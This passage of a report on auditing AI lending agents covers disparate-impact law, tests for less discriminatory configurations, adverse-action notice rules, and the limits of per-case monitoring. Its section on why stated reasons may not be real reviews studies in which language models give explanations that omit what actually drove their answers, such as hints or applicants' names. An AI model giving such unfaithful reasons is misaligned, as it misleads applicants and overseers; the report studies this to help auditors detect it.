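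### Which part of the agent is the policy

A judgment call can count as a policy, just as a rule in a credit manual does. The Supreme Court addressed this in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). Clara Watson, a Black teller in Texas, applied for four promotions, and white supervisors gave all four jobs to white candidates. The bank had no formal criteria and relied on the supervisors' judgment. All eight justices who took part agreed that employees can challenge discretionary decisions for disparate impact. Otherwise, an employer could escape liability for a discriminatory test by adding a short interview and calling the whole process subjective, and a bank could do much the same by letting an AI agent make exceptions to a fixed cutoff.

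The Court cautioned that leaving decisions to supervisors should not by itself suggest discrimination. The justices disagreed about what a plaintiff must prove, and four of them wrote that the plaintiff must isolate the specific practice responsible for the gap. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), an age discrimination case, the Court rejected a claim from older police officers who had shown only that a pay plan was less generous to them, without identifying which part of the plan caused this.

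"The agent" may be too broad a target for the same reason. An auditor should look for the component that produces the gap.

| Possible policy | Example of a problem | Change to test |
|---|---|---|
| Credit manual | It excludes income from jobs begun in the past year | Count documented income from these jobs |
| Prompt | It tells the agent to be cautious about irregular earnings | Remove the instruction |
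| Tool | The document reader misreads some foreign payslips | Supply the correct figures |
| Model | It finds letters in less fluent English less convincing | Use another model with the same prompt, manual and tools |
| Grant of discretion | The agent may make exceptions without written criteria | Set fixed criteria for exceptions |

An auditor can get unusually direct evidence that a component contributes to a disparity by rerunning past applications with only that component changed. If the approval gap falls from eight percentage points to four, the old version of the component accounts for about four points of the gap.

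### When one agent decides every case

Courts in lending cases have treated the grant of discretion as a policy in itself. In *Miller v. Countrywide Bank* (D. Mass. 2008), Black borrowers challenged a mortgage lender that calculated a base rate from each customer's credit risk, then let loan officers and brokers add charges at their discretion. The borrowers alleged that Black customers were over three times as likely as white customers to receive a high-cost home loan. Countrywide replied that it had no policy and simply let its staff negotiate. The judge held that the lack of a policy could itself be the unlawful practice, and let the case proceed. She found it hard to imagine why subjective factors unrelated to creditworthiness should matter at all. A bank can more easily defend an AI agent's discretion to weigh savings or job history, which do bear on repayment.

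The best-known settlement of this kind involved Ally, a large car lender. Ally set a base rate for each buyer and let car dealers add a capped markup and profit from it. In December 2013, the CFPB and the Justice Department alleged that about 235,000 Black, Hispanic and Asian borrowers had paid markups averaging 0.20 to 0.29 percentage points more than those of similar white borrowers. Ally agreed to pay $98 million, including $80 million for the borrowers. The agencies did not need to show that any particular dealer was biased, because they were challenging Ally's policy of allowing markups. They had estimated borrowers' race with BISG, and critics argued that this overstated the harm. Congress overturned the CFPB's guidance on car lending in 2018. Regulators could not bring the same disparate-impact claim under ECOA while the 2026 rule stands.

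Private borrowers have found such cases harder to bring as a group. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women who worked for Wal-Mart sue as a class over pay and promotion, which local managers had wide discretion to decide. The law firm Goodwin (2011) explained that the managers worked in different stores and regions and had no "common mode of exercising discretion". Proof that one manager had misused that discretion would not show whether another had.

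Courts soon applied this reasoning to mortgages. A federal judge in Kentucky who heard the claims against Countrywide wrote that it "defies belief" that thousands of loan officers across the country would all discriminate in a similar way (*Bricker Graydon's Kentucky District Court's Denial of Class Certification in Mortgage Lending Case*). An appeals court agreed. According to Justia's summary of that ruling, *Miller v. Countrywide Fin. Corp* (2013), the borrowers had challenged local agents' broad discretion without claiming that any uniform policy guided how those agents used it.

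A single AI agent seems to supply what these plaintiffs lacked. If one model with one prompt decides every exception, thousands of decisions could quite plausibly share the same bias. The prompt is also the kind of central guidance missing in the Countrywide case. Even when human staff make the decisions, a company-wide policy can be enough for a class action. Skadden (2013), another law firm, described a ruling that let Black financial advisers at Merrill Lynch litigate as a class, despite *Dukes*, whether the company's employment policies were discriminatory.

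The bank can reply that *Dukes* was about who may sue together, so a common agent helps borrowers form a class but doesn't prove that any policy has an unlawful effect. It could also argue that its borrowers have little in common beyond a software supplier, because the agent may be less uniform than it looks. The agent reads different letters, may retrieve different passages of the manual, and can give a different answer on the same file if run again. Underwriters change some of its answers, and the bank may have used several versions of it during the year.

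The argument for a common policy still seems strong if the reruns support it. If the gap appears in most branches and months, and falls whenever the auditor removes one instruction from the prompt, that instruction is a common policy in any ordinary sense. If the gap appears only in files with handwritten letters, the common policy may be limited to how the agent handles those letters. The court cases all concerned human decision-makers, so a court would have to extend them to AI agents. The question matters less to regulators because, as Bricker Graydon's *No Class, No Problem* points out, a government enforcement suit doesn't have to meet the class-action test.

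### Searching for a less harmful alternative

The search for alternatives begins with the reruns already used to test causation. The auditor changes the prompt, the document rules, the exception criteria or the model, one at a time, and reruns the same applications. For each configuration, the auditor records the approval gap and the predicted losses. Losses have to be predicted because nobody knows whether the applicants the bank refused would have repaid:

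$$\text{loss rate}(c)=\frac{\sum_i a_i(c)\,M_i\,q_i}{\sum_i a_i(c)\,M_i}$$

Here $a_i(c)$ is the share of runs in which configuration *c* approves application *i*, $M_i$ is the loan amount, and $q_i$ is the share of that amount that the bank expects to lose. The estimate of $q_i$ must come from a separate risk model that uses facts the agent didn't produce.

The bank from the statistical example had 2,000 white and 400 Black mortgage applicants. Suppose its agent ignores income from second jobs begun in the past year and may allow exceptions up to a debt ratio of 45%. The auditor compares this configuration, A, with two others. B counts income from second jobs held for at least six months if the applicant sends payslips. C keeps A's income rule but allows exceptions up to 50%. All the loans are for $250,000.

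| Configuration | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Gap | Predicted loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: current rules | 1,600 (80%) | 288 (72%) | 8 points | 0.50% |
| B: counts more second jobs | 1,630 (81.5%) | 310 (77.5%) | 4 points | 0.50% |
| C: allows higher debt ratios | 1,720 (86%) | 336 (84%) | 2 points | 0.62% |

B has the same loss rate as A but half the gap, and the 52 extra loans are no riskier than the ones the bank already makes. Unless B has some other drawback, such as much more work checking payslips, the bank would struggle to justify keeping A.

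C sits further down and to the right, so choosing between B and C means trading a smaller gap against higher losses. Economists call the set of such choices a Pareto frontier, on which no configuration can be improved on one measure without doing worse on the other. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes less discriminatory alternatives the same way.

Whether the bank may reject C depends partly on what the additional loans would earn. Compared with A, C adds 168 loans worth $42 million, with a predicted loss of 2%, or $840,000. If the bank would earn only $400,000 on these loans before losses, it has a good reason to refuse them, but if it would earn $1.5 million, it would need a better reason than the higher loss rate. HUD's rule doesn't specify how much extra cost a lender must accept. The four justices in *Watson* considered an alternative's cost and other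 burdens relevant to whether it would serve the business equally well.

Rerunning the same files also makes the comparison more precise. If B approves everyone whom A approves, the four-point reduction in the gap has a standard error of about 1.2 points. With two separate sets of applicants of the same size, the standard error would be about 3.3 points, and the reduction could easily be due to chance. The agent's inconsistency between runs adds some uncertainty, which the auditor can reduce by running each file several times.

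The reruns can't show how applicants would have responded to a new request. Under B, the bank asks for payslips, and some people won't send them. If a quarter of the 52 extra applicants in each group gave up, as in the earlier example of document requests, the gap would be about five points instead of four. The bank can check this by trying B on new applications for a few weeks. It should also check other groups before adopting B, since a rule that narrows the racial gap could widen the gap between older and younger applicants.

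### What a search can miss

Changing one component at a time can miss improvements that need two changes together. Suppose the manual excludes recent second jobs and the prompt warns against irregular income. Changing either alone may have no effect, because the other still leads the agent to ignore the job. An auditor with three versions of each of four components would have 81 combinations to test. Testing each combination once on all 2,400 applications would take 194,400 runs, but using only the marginal applications, a fifth of the total, would take 38,880.

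Comparing many configurations can also make one look better by chance. If 50 configurations have the same true gap, but their measured gaps vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the smallest measured gap will be about 2.2 points below the average. The auditor should therefore choose a configuration using one set of applications and confirm the result on another.

Most research on these searches concerns scoring models that a lender trains itself. Developers can often train many models that are about equally accurate but differ in how they treat groups, a property called model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) concludes from this that a less discriminatory alternative nearly always exists when an algorithm has a disparate impact, and that businesses should make reasonable efforts to find one. It seems plausible that such alternatives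 exist for agents too, because agents have so many adjustable parts. But an alternative may offer only a small improvement or be expensive to find.

A bank also needs to know when it can stop looking for a less discriminatory alternative. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a method for developers who repeatedly retrain a model with different random starting points. After each round, the method calculates an upper limit that, with high probability, holds for how much further retraining could reduce the disparity. If the limit is small, a developer could use it to show a court that more retraining would probably achieve little. The limit doesn't cover other changes, such as a new rule on payslips. For an agent, those changes may matter more than further rewording of the prompt.

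Outsiders are much less able than the bank to find a less discriminatory alternative. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* notes that straightforward ways of finding one require the trained model, much of its training data, or both. For an agent, a plaintiff would instead need the full configuration, the applicants' files and permission to run thousands of tests. The bank controls all of these, but HUD's rule requires the plaintiff to prove that the alternative exists.

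Black and Bogen (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending for *The Fair Lending Model* and found that lenders' methods of searching for less discriminatory algorithms vary widely. Supervisors' examinations had been the main reason for compliance work. If that is right, national banks may search less now that the OCC has told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact.

### Whether choosing by racial results is itself discrimination

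A bank that adopts B after seeing that it helps Black applicants has, in one sense, made a decision because of race. Critics of disparate impact argue that this is disparate treatment. Their best precedent is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated, since it lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

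HUD made a broader version of the argument in an August 2026 notice about organisations that receive federal funds. It said the threat of disparate-impact liability pushes these organisations to consider race and perhaps use it to change the results. It relied partly on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard. Lenders face a similar risk under the CFPB's ban on intentional proxies. If a bank kept adjusting its rule on second jobs until enough Black applicants passed, a refused white applicant could claim that the rule had become an intentional proxy for race.

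Defenders of the search reply that B treats every applicant alike. The agent doesn't know anyone's race, and a white applicant with an eight-month-old second job benefits as much as a Black one. The pricing correction that Coots and colleagues tested, by contrast, used each borrower's race in the calculation. The search also differs from New Haven's decision to throw out results that particular firefighters had already earned, because a bank that changes its rules for future applicants takes nothing away from anyone. And the third step of the legal test would make little sense if it were illegal for a lender to look for the alternative that step concerns.

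The majority opinion in *Inclusive Communities* warned against injecting race into every housing decision and said that remedies with racial targets or quotas might raise difficult constitutional questions. But it said that courts should try to remove racial disparities by race-neutral means, and that "mere awareness of race" does not doom a housing authority's efforts to do so.

The defenders have the better argument for a change like B, which has a sound credit reason and approves more people in both groups. Their argument would be much weaker for a configuration that narrowed the gap only by refusing more white applicants, or for a search that stopped when it reached a target ratio. A bank can reduce the risk by writing down a credit reason and a loss limit for each candidate configuration before anyone sees results by race, and by rejecting any that lacks a sound reason or exceeds the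 limit. It should then rerun the chosen configuration with applicants' names changed, to check that the new rules haven't made its decisions depend on race. Even with these steps, a court might disagree with the defenders.

The balance of risk is different for credit cards and other unsecured loans. While the 2026 rule stands, ECOA doesn't require a bank to look for alternatives, but it still lets an applicant sue over a choice made because of race. Some banks may therefore stop searching. They would still face disparate-impact claims in some states, and they would miss configurations like B, which in the example found 52 sound loans that the bank had been turning away.

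## Checking the reasons given to applicants

A bank that refuses someone credit in the United States usually has to give its reasons, or offer to give them. An auditor should test these reasons as well as the decision, because an agent can write a notice that contains every required element but gives a reason that had nothing to do with the refusal. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* describes the ECOA notice as a way to make underwriting more transparent and to protect applicants. A false reason defeats both purposes, and it also hides discrimination if the agent reacted to the applicant's name.

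### Who gets a notice, and when

Under Regulation B, "adverse action" includes refusing credit on roughly the terms requested, refusing a higher limit that a customer asked for, and closing or cutting one customer's account when similar customers keep theirs. CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* sets these deadlines for consumer credit:

| What the lender does | Deadline for the notice |
|---|---|
| Refuses a complete application | 30 days after receiving it |
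| Refuses an incomplete application | 30 days after refusing it |
| Closes or cuts an existing account | 30 days after doing so |
| Makes a counteroffer that the applicant doesn't accept | 90 days after making the offer |

The notice must normally be in writing. It has to include the decision, the lender's name and address, a standard paragraph about ECOA and the name of the federal agency that supervises the lender. It must also either list the lender's specific reasons or tell applicants they have 60 days to ask for them. If they ask, the lender has 30 days to answer. Joint applicants share one notice. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can do all of this orally.

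The rules for business borrowers are looser. If the business has revenue of $1 million or less, the lender can refuse the application orally and can explain the business's right to reasons when it applies. A larger business gets written reasons only if it asks for them in writing within 60 days.

The option to give reasons later is risky when an agent makes the decision. A lender could refuse an application 30 days after receiving it, receive the applicant's request for reasons 60 days after that, and answer 30 days later. In those four months the lender may have replaced the model, and the new one would be explaining a decision it didn't make. The lender should have the agent record its reasons when it decides, even if the lender doesn't send them to the applicant then.

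An agent that chats with customers can also refuse an application without anyone at the bank realising. Suppose someone asks whether the bank would give them a mortgage, and the agent checks their record and says no because of a past bankruptcy. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation of the rule, treats this as a refusal of credit, so the bank must give them a notice. An auditor can search the chat logs for such replies and check whether a notice followed.

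Many of an agent's judgments never lead to a notice. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that a lender owes no further notice to an applicant who doesn't reply to a written request for a missing document, as long as the lender set a reasonable deadline and warned that it would otherwise drop the application. The women in the earlier example who gave up after the agent asked for more documents would never learn why it asked them.

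Under the notice rules, a lender without enough information to decide may refuse the application as incomplete or ask for what is missing. Applicants D and G from the file comparison had each sent one paystub instead of two, and the agent refused D but asked G for the other paystub. Both responses could comply with the notice rules, but choosing between them by race would still violate ECOA.

### What "specific" and "principal" mean

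The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB sets no fixed number but advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. Each reason must accurately describe a factor the lender considered. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough.

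For a judgmental system, the reasons must relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed in the applicant's record. The quoted comment was written with a loan officer in mind. If an agent makes the decision, the natural reading is that the reasons must relate to what the agent reviewed.

Many banks will combine a credit score with an agent. If the applicant fails on the score, the reasons in the notice must come from the score. If the applicant passes and the agent then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the agent's review. If the score puts the applicant in a grey band and the agent then refuses the loan, the notice must include reasons from both. An auditor can check this quite easily by comparing each notice with the stage at which the application failed.

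CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* reproduces the sample forms in Regulation B. The best-known form has a checklist that includes "unable to verify income" and "excessive obligations in relation to income". Under the appendix, a lender whose actual reasons aren't listed doesn't satisfy the rule by ticking the closest one. Agents make this problem worse because they can react to things no checklist includes, such as the tone of a letter.

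A ticked box can also be accurate but unhelpful. In the example that opened this report, if the agent leaves out the second job and the bank refuses the loan, the bank could truthfully tick "excessive obligations in relation to income". But the applicant would learn much more from "we did not count income from a job that you began seven months ago", and could apply again once the job had lasted longer.

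### Credit reports and other outside information

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires separate disclosures when a consumer report, such as a credit report, contributes to a refusal. The lender must name the company that supplied the report, explain that the company didn't make the decision, and tell applicants that they can get a free copy and dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit enquiries.

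A bank that discloses its use of a credit report, or lists what lowered the applicant's score, still has to give the reasons ECOA requires. If it refused a loan because of missed payments on the report, the notice has to mention the missed payments as well as the report. Listing what lowered the score isn't enough either, because it doesn't explain why the bank refused the loan.

The applicant's rights depend on where the information came from. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives rent history as an example. If a reporting company supplied it, the lender must name the company. If the landlord supplied it directly, the FCRA instead requires the lender to tell applicants that they can ask in writing what kind of information the lender used.

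This matters for agents that search for information on their own. If an agent looks up an applicant's employer online, finds a report that the company is closing and refuses the loan, it has probably used outside information, and the notice should state that right. The auditor can list the tools the agent used in each refusal and check that the notice has the matching disclosures.

### The withdrawn guidance

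The CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. Circular 2022-03 explained that a lender can't excuse a vague notice by saying its algorithm is too complex to understand. Circular 2023-03 dealt with the sample checklist and asked for more detail than many lenders gave. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases would probably have to describe them more precisely than "purchasing history".

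The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as calling the withdrawal "not necessarily final". According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), the CFPB did not dispute any document's content in the withdrawal notice, and its general reason was that it now prefers not to issue guidance.

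Regulation B itself has not changed and still requires specific and accurate reasons, even when a bank uses a complicated model. The withdrawal mainly affects how much detail a notice needs. A bank now has a better chance of defending a broad reason such as "purchasing history", but it is no safer if its agent gives the wrong reason.

Officials still consider explainability an unsolved problem. In a speech on 16 November, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that AI developers struggle to make their models "well controlled, numerically and legally precise, explainable, and replicable", and that regulators need to reduce the risk of AI reinforcing biases in consumer lending (Reuters, *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 2026). The speech creates no new duty, but it suggests what Federal Reserve examiners may ask about.

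Better Markets (2026), an advocacy group, told members of Congress that if a lender can't explain why a model refused someone credit, the model isn't ready for use. ECOA already requires something close to this. But an agent can always produce an explanation, so the bank needs a way to check whether it's true.

### European rights to an explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. It must normally let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of these decisions.

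In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU heard the case of a German loan applicant whom a bank had rejected after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that only recommends an outcome, if underwriters nearly always follow its recommendation.

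*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It could be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, but a mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show those secrets to a regulator or court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

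The new consumer credit directive goes further in one respect, because its right to human intervention applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if a person makes the decision. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view and request a review. When a lender refuses an application, it must tell the consumer without delay and, where relevant, mention the automated processing and the right to a human assessment. The directive generally covers loans of up to €100,000, excludes mortgages and leaves the details to national law.

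Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so it may add little for consumer loans but could matter more for mortgages. Lenders should check whether the proposed delay to the Act's high-risk rules affects Article 86.

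The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22, but banks there must still tell people about significant automated decisions, let them challenge the result, and let them ask for human intervention.

The European approach produces reasons that are easier for auditors to check. Giving "length of residence" as the reason could satisfy US law, but it's hard to say what evidence would prove it wrong. "You would probably have got the loan if you had lived there for two years" is a prediction that the bank can test by rerunning the agent with that change.

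### When the bank refuses an account

When a US bank refuses to open an ordinary account, the applicant often learns much less than someone refused credit, because ECOA's notice rules cover only credit. If the bank relied on a report from a company that tracks people's past bank accounts, the FCRA requires the bank to name that company. Otherwise, federal law generally doesn't require the bank to give a reason.

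The EU gives more protection to consumers who apply for a basic payment account. A bank that refuses them must tell them why in writing, unless the explanation would harm national security or public policy, or break the rules against money laundering.

That last exception matters because suspicion reports are secret. A US bank that reports a customer to the authorities for suspicious activity may not reveal that the report exists. EU and UK law also forbid tipping off customers. The secrecy doesn't cover every fact behind the report, so a bank can often still tell a customer that it couldn't verify an address. Many banks still prefer to give no details.

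An agent can reveal that the bank has filed a confidential report without mentioning the report. Suppose it normally gives a reason for refusing an account but writes "we are unable to discuss this decision" whenever the bank has filed a report. Anyone who knows the pattern can tell that a report was filed. The bank should use the same fixed wording for all refusals at that stage of the process, and test whether the agent keeps to it when a customer asks directly about a report.

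If the message to the applicant is vague, the auditor can't test it and has to use the reason recorded in the bank's own system. If that reason is an address mismatch, the auditor can remove the mismatch and see whether the agent opens the account. When a file contains a suspicion report, only people legally allowed to see such reports can run this test. The bank should include these files in the audit, because an agent that is too quick to suspect customers of one nationality would probably do the most harm in these cases.

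### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. When a bank asks it to explain a refusal, the model receives the applicant's file and the decision, and generates an explanation that fits both. Its training data included many refusal letters, so it can produce a plausible reason without using the calculations that led to the decision.

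In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Inside the model, one set of calculations estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it instead described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

People also give reasons that leave out what influenced their choice. In a 1977 paper, psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right more than three times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as the reason. A loan officer's reasons may be no more reliable than an agent's, but an auditor can rerun the agent to check its reasons.

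*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment on language models, which used models that are now long obsolete. The researchers pushed the models towards wrong answers, for example by making "A" the correct answer to every sample question in the prompt. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The researchers checked 426 of the models' explanations for their wrong answers, and only one mentioned the influence.

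Newer models that reason at length before answering do better but are still unreliable. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Claude's reasoning was longer when it didn't mention the hint, at about 2,060 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 1,440. An auditor therefore shouldn't trust a memo more because it is thorough.

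Rates vary greatly between models and tasks. Also in 2025, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. Some models tended to answer yes to both, with a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o-mini showed this kind of pattern on 13% of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned at length, on 0.04%.

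In 2025, the evaluation group METR repeated the hint experiment with hints that were harder to use, such as ones that required a difficult calculation. The models then nearly always showed that work in their reasoning, presumably because they couldn't do it otherwise. This is reassuring about complicated schemes, but a model needs no calculation to react to a name, so its reasoning can easily leave out that influence.

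In hiring experiments by Karvonen and Marks, race and sex affected the models' decisions, but their written reasoning gave no sign of it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* found that applicants' English proficiency and the formality of their writing also affected models' decisions without being mentioned in the reasoning. None of these experiments tested an agent that a bank uses, and most of the models are no longer current, so a bank can't use these results to estimate how many of its own notices are wrong.

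### Testing a stated reason

If income was the reason for a refusal, sufficient income should change the outcome. The auditor can test this by changing the factor named in the notice, leaving everything else alone and rerunning the agent. Let $a(x)$ be the share of runs in which the agent approves the original file, and $a(x_r)$ the share after the auditor has corrected factor *r*. The effect of the factor is:

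$$E_r = a(x_r) - a(x)$$

A principal reason should have a large effect on the decision, and no factor missing from the notice should have a larger one. The auditor therefore also has to change several factors that the notice doesn't mention.

The new value should be good enough to pass but not exceptional, since almost any agent would approve someone whose income had tripled. An auditor can change the applicant's debt ratio to the average among applicants whom the agent narrowly approved. This adapts one of Regulation B's methods for choosing the reasons behind a low credit score, which compares the applicant with people who only just passed.

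As with a changed name, the rest of the file has to match, including the paystubs and bank deposits.

Here are two invented refusals, in which each version of the file was run 100 times. The bank told J that the reason was "excessive obligations in relation to income" and told K that it was "length of employment". K has worked in the same job for 14 months and sent a letter, in imperfect English, explaining an earlier gap in employment.

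| Version of the file | J: approvals | K: approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 12 |
| Lower debt ratio | 91 | 21 |
| Six years in the same job | 9 | 15 |
| A year of savings | 24 | 19 |
| Same facts in a letter in fluent English | 7 | 74 |

The reason given to J passes the check. J earns $6,000 a month and would have debt payments of $2,820, a ratio of 47%. Raising the income to $7,050 lowers the ratio to 40%, and approvals rise from 6 to 91. No other change raises approvals nearly as much. The bank could tell J how much more income would probably have been enough, which is the sort of explanation the Court described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

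The notice gave K the wrong main reason for the refusal. Six years in the same job would have raised approvals by only three points, which is less than one standard error (about five points) and could easily be chance. Rewriting the letter raised them by 62 points, so the agent refused K mainly because of how the letter was written. The bank needs to fix the agent and reconsider K's application, then look for other applicants with similar letters. Correcting the notice isn't enough, because penalising imperfect English may itself be unlawful.

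Some notices fail before any rerun, because a vague phrase such as "elevated risk" gives the auditor no factor to change.

The auditor should decide in advance what counts as a pass. A reasonable rule might require that changing the stated factor raise the approval rate by at least 30 percentage points, and by more than changing any factor the notice omits. This rule tests whether the stated reason is believable, and US law sets no such threshold.

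The auditor should also compare the results between groups. Suppose the auditor tests 100 notices to white applicants and 100 to Black applicants, and the stated reason passes in 92 of the notices to white applicants and 78 of those to Black applicants. The 14-point gap is about 2.8 standard errors, which suggests that the agent's refusals of Black applicants more often depend on something the notices omit. The auditor should find out what that is.

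### When factors interact

A reason can pass the test and still leave out discrimination. The agent refused applicant A over the debt ratio, but the earlier rerun showed that A's name also mattered. Now suppose the auditor also lowers the ratio to 42%, just under the limit:

| Debt ratio | Approvals under A's own name | Approvals under white names |
|---|---|---|
| 44.1% | 30 | 80 |
| 42% | 96 | 97 |

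The debt ratio was a real reason, since correcting it raises approvals by 66 points. But its effect was that large only because of the name. The agent usually approved applicants with a white name despite the same ratio, and the name made almost no difference once the ratio was under the limit. An auditor who tested only the stated reason would have passed this notice. The notice would also pass under the rule above, because the name's effect, at 50 points, is smaller than the ratio's. So testing the stated reason can't replace testing for discrimination, and any effect of a name is a problem however large the other effects are.

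A real reason can also fail the test. Suppose an applicant has a debt ratio of 52% and a credit score of 610, either of which would normally be enough for a refusal. The agent approves the original file in 2% of runs, compared with 5% when only the ratio is improved, 6% when only the score is improved, and 92% when both are. Changing one factor at a time makes each look irrelevant, though both were good reasons. Regulation B requires the stated reasons to be the factors the lender actually considered, which aren't always the ones that would have changed the outcome on their own.

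One solution is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains of a joint effort. The auditor corrects the factors in every possible order and averages how much each adds when its turn comes. If $v(S)$ is the approval rate after correcting the set of factors *S*, then with *n* factors in all, factor *i* gets:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S \not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

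The auditor can correct two factors in only two orders. Correcting the debt ratio adds 3 points if the auditor does it first and 86 points if the auditor does it second, for an average of 44.5. Correcting the score adds 4 points if it comes first and 87 if it comes second, for an average of 45.5. The two averages add up to the full 90-point change, and both factors clearly belong in the notice.

Four factors have 16 combinations, so running each one 100 times would take 1,600 runs per applicant. That is too many for every refusal but feasible for a few dozen disputed ones. Some combinations also make little sense, such as a high income with no job, so the agent's answers to those files are not very informative.

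These tests apply to the agent's own decision. If an underwriter made the final decision, the notice has to reflect the underwriter's reasons, and rerunning the agent shows only how its recommendation would have changed.

### Letting fixed rules decide

A bank can avoid much of this trouble by using fixed rules, rather than the model, to decide applications. The rules produce a code for each reason for refusal, such as a debt ratio over 43%, and the model only turns the codes into a readable letter. The reasons are correct before the model writes the letter because they come from the same rules used to make the decision.

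The auditor still has to check that the letter matches the codes. A model might add "limited credit history" because it often appears alongside the reason in the codes, or it might make a specific reason too vague. Software can catch most of these errors by comparing the two. A bank might also question whether it needs a model to write the letter, since an ordinary template can't add a reason that isn't in the codes.

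This design puts marginal applicants at a disadvantage. The rules can't take account of a letter explaining a missed payment, or of a strength that nobody thought to include in them, so they may lead to refusals of people whom a sensible underwriter would have approved. They can also affect groups unequally, though a written rule is much easier to test and change than a model's tendencies.

An agent can also regain discretion through the inputs to the rules, for example by choosing whether to count a second job when it calculates an applicant's income.

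A compromise is to have the agent answer a fixed list of narrow questions, such as whether the applicant documented the second job or whether the letter explains the missed payment, and then use rules to turn the answers into a decision. The agent's answers can still be biased, but each refusal depends on specific answers that the bank can put in the notice, the applicant can dispute and the auditor can test. For most banks this seems better than letting an agent decide freely and explain itself afterwards, at least until agents' explanations become more reliable. It works less well for business loans and other files that vary too much for a fixed list of questions.

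## What monitoring single cases can and cannot show

Banks also check decisions one at a time, as the agent makes them or soon after. An employee or a second language model reads each file and either approves the decision before it takes effect or watches and intervenes if something looks wrong. This per-case monitoring catches many errors, but it is a poor way to find discrimination, since a biased agent could pass every review.

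### What one file can reveal

A reviewer can find any error that shows in the file itself. If the agent refuses someone for a debt ratio of 41% when the limit is 43%, it has breached policy. If its memo mentions a bankruptcy that isn't in the credit report, the agent has invented a fact. The memo may refer openly to a protected characteristic, for example by listing as a concern that an applicant is close to retirement or might go on maternity leave. The notice to the applicant may lack a specific reason.

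Software can do much of this work by recalculating ratios, matching each claim in the memo to a document and searching the text for suspect phrases. Even crude text searches seem to pick up some real signs of bias. Zhao and colleagues used a word list to flag possible bias in their hiring agents' private notes, then had two language models judge 360 of the notes. The odds that a judge found a note relevant to bias were about four times as high for flagged notes as for unflagged ones. Such a search only works if the agent writes its bias down, and an agent's stated reasons often leave out what influenced it.

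### Why clean files don't show equal treatment

Suppose 100 white and 100 Black applicants have similar marginal files. The agent approves 60 of the white applicants and 45 of the Black applicants. All 95 refusals comply with policy, because policy allowed either decision. A careful reviewer who reads all 95 finds nothing wrong.

The agent's refusal rate was 15 percentage points higher for Black applicants than for white applicants. This gap is about 2.1 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. If the agent had approved Black applicants at the white applicants' rate, it would have refused 40 of them instead of 55. But nothing in the files distinguishes the 15 extra refusals from the other 40, so a reviewer could not identify them by reading all 55.

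An applicant's file alone can't show whether the agent treated them equally. Equal treatment could mean that the agent would have made the same decision on the same file from a white applicant, or that it approves similar people in each group equally often. A reviewer who reads only refusals can't calculate those approval rates, because the approvals are missing.

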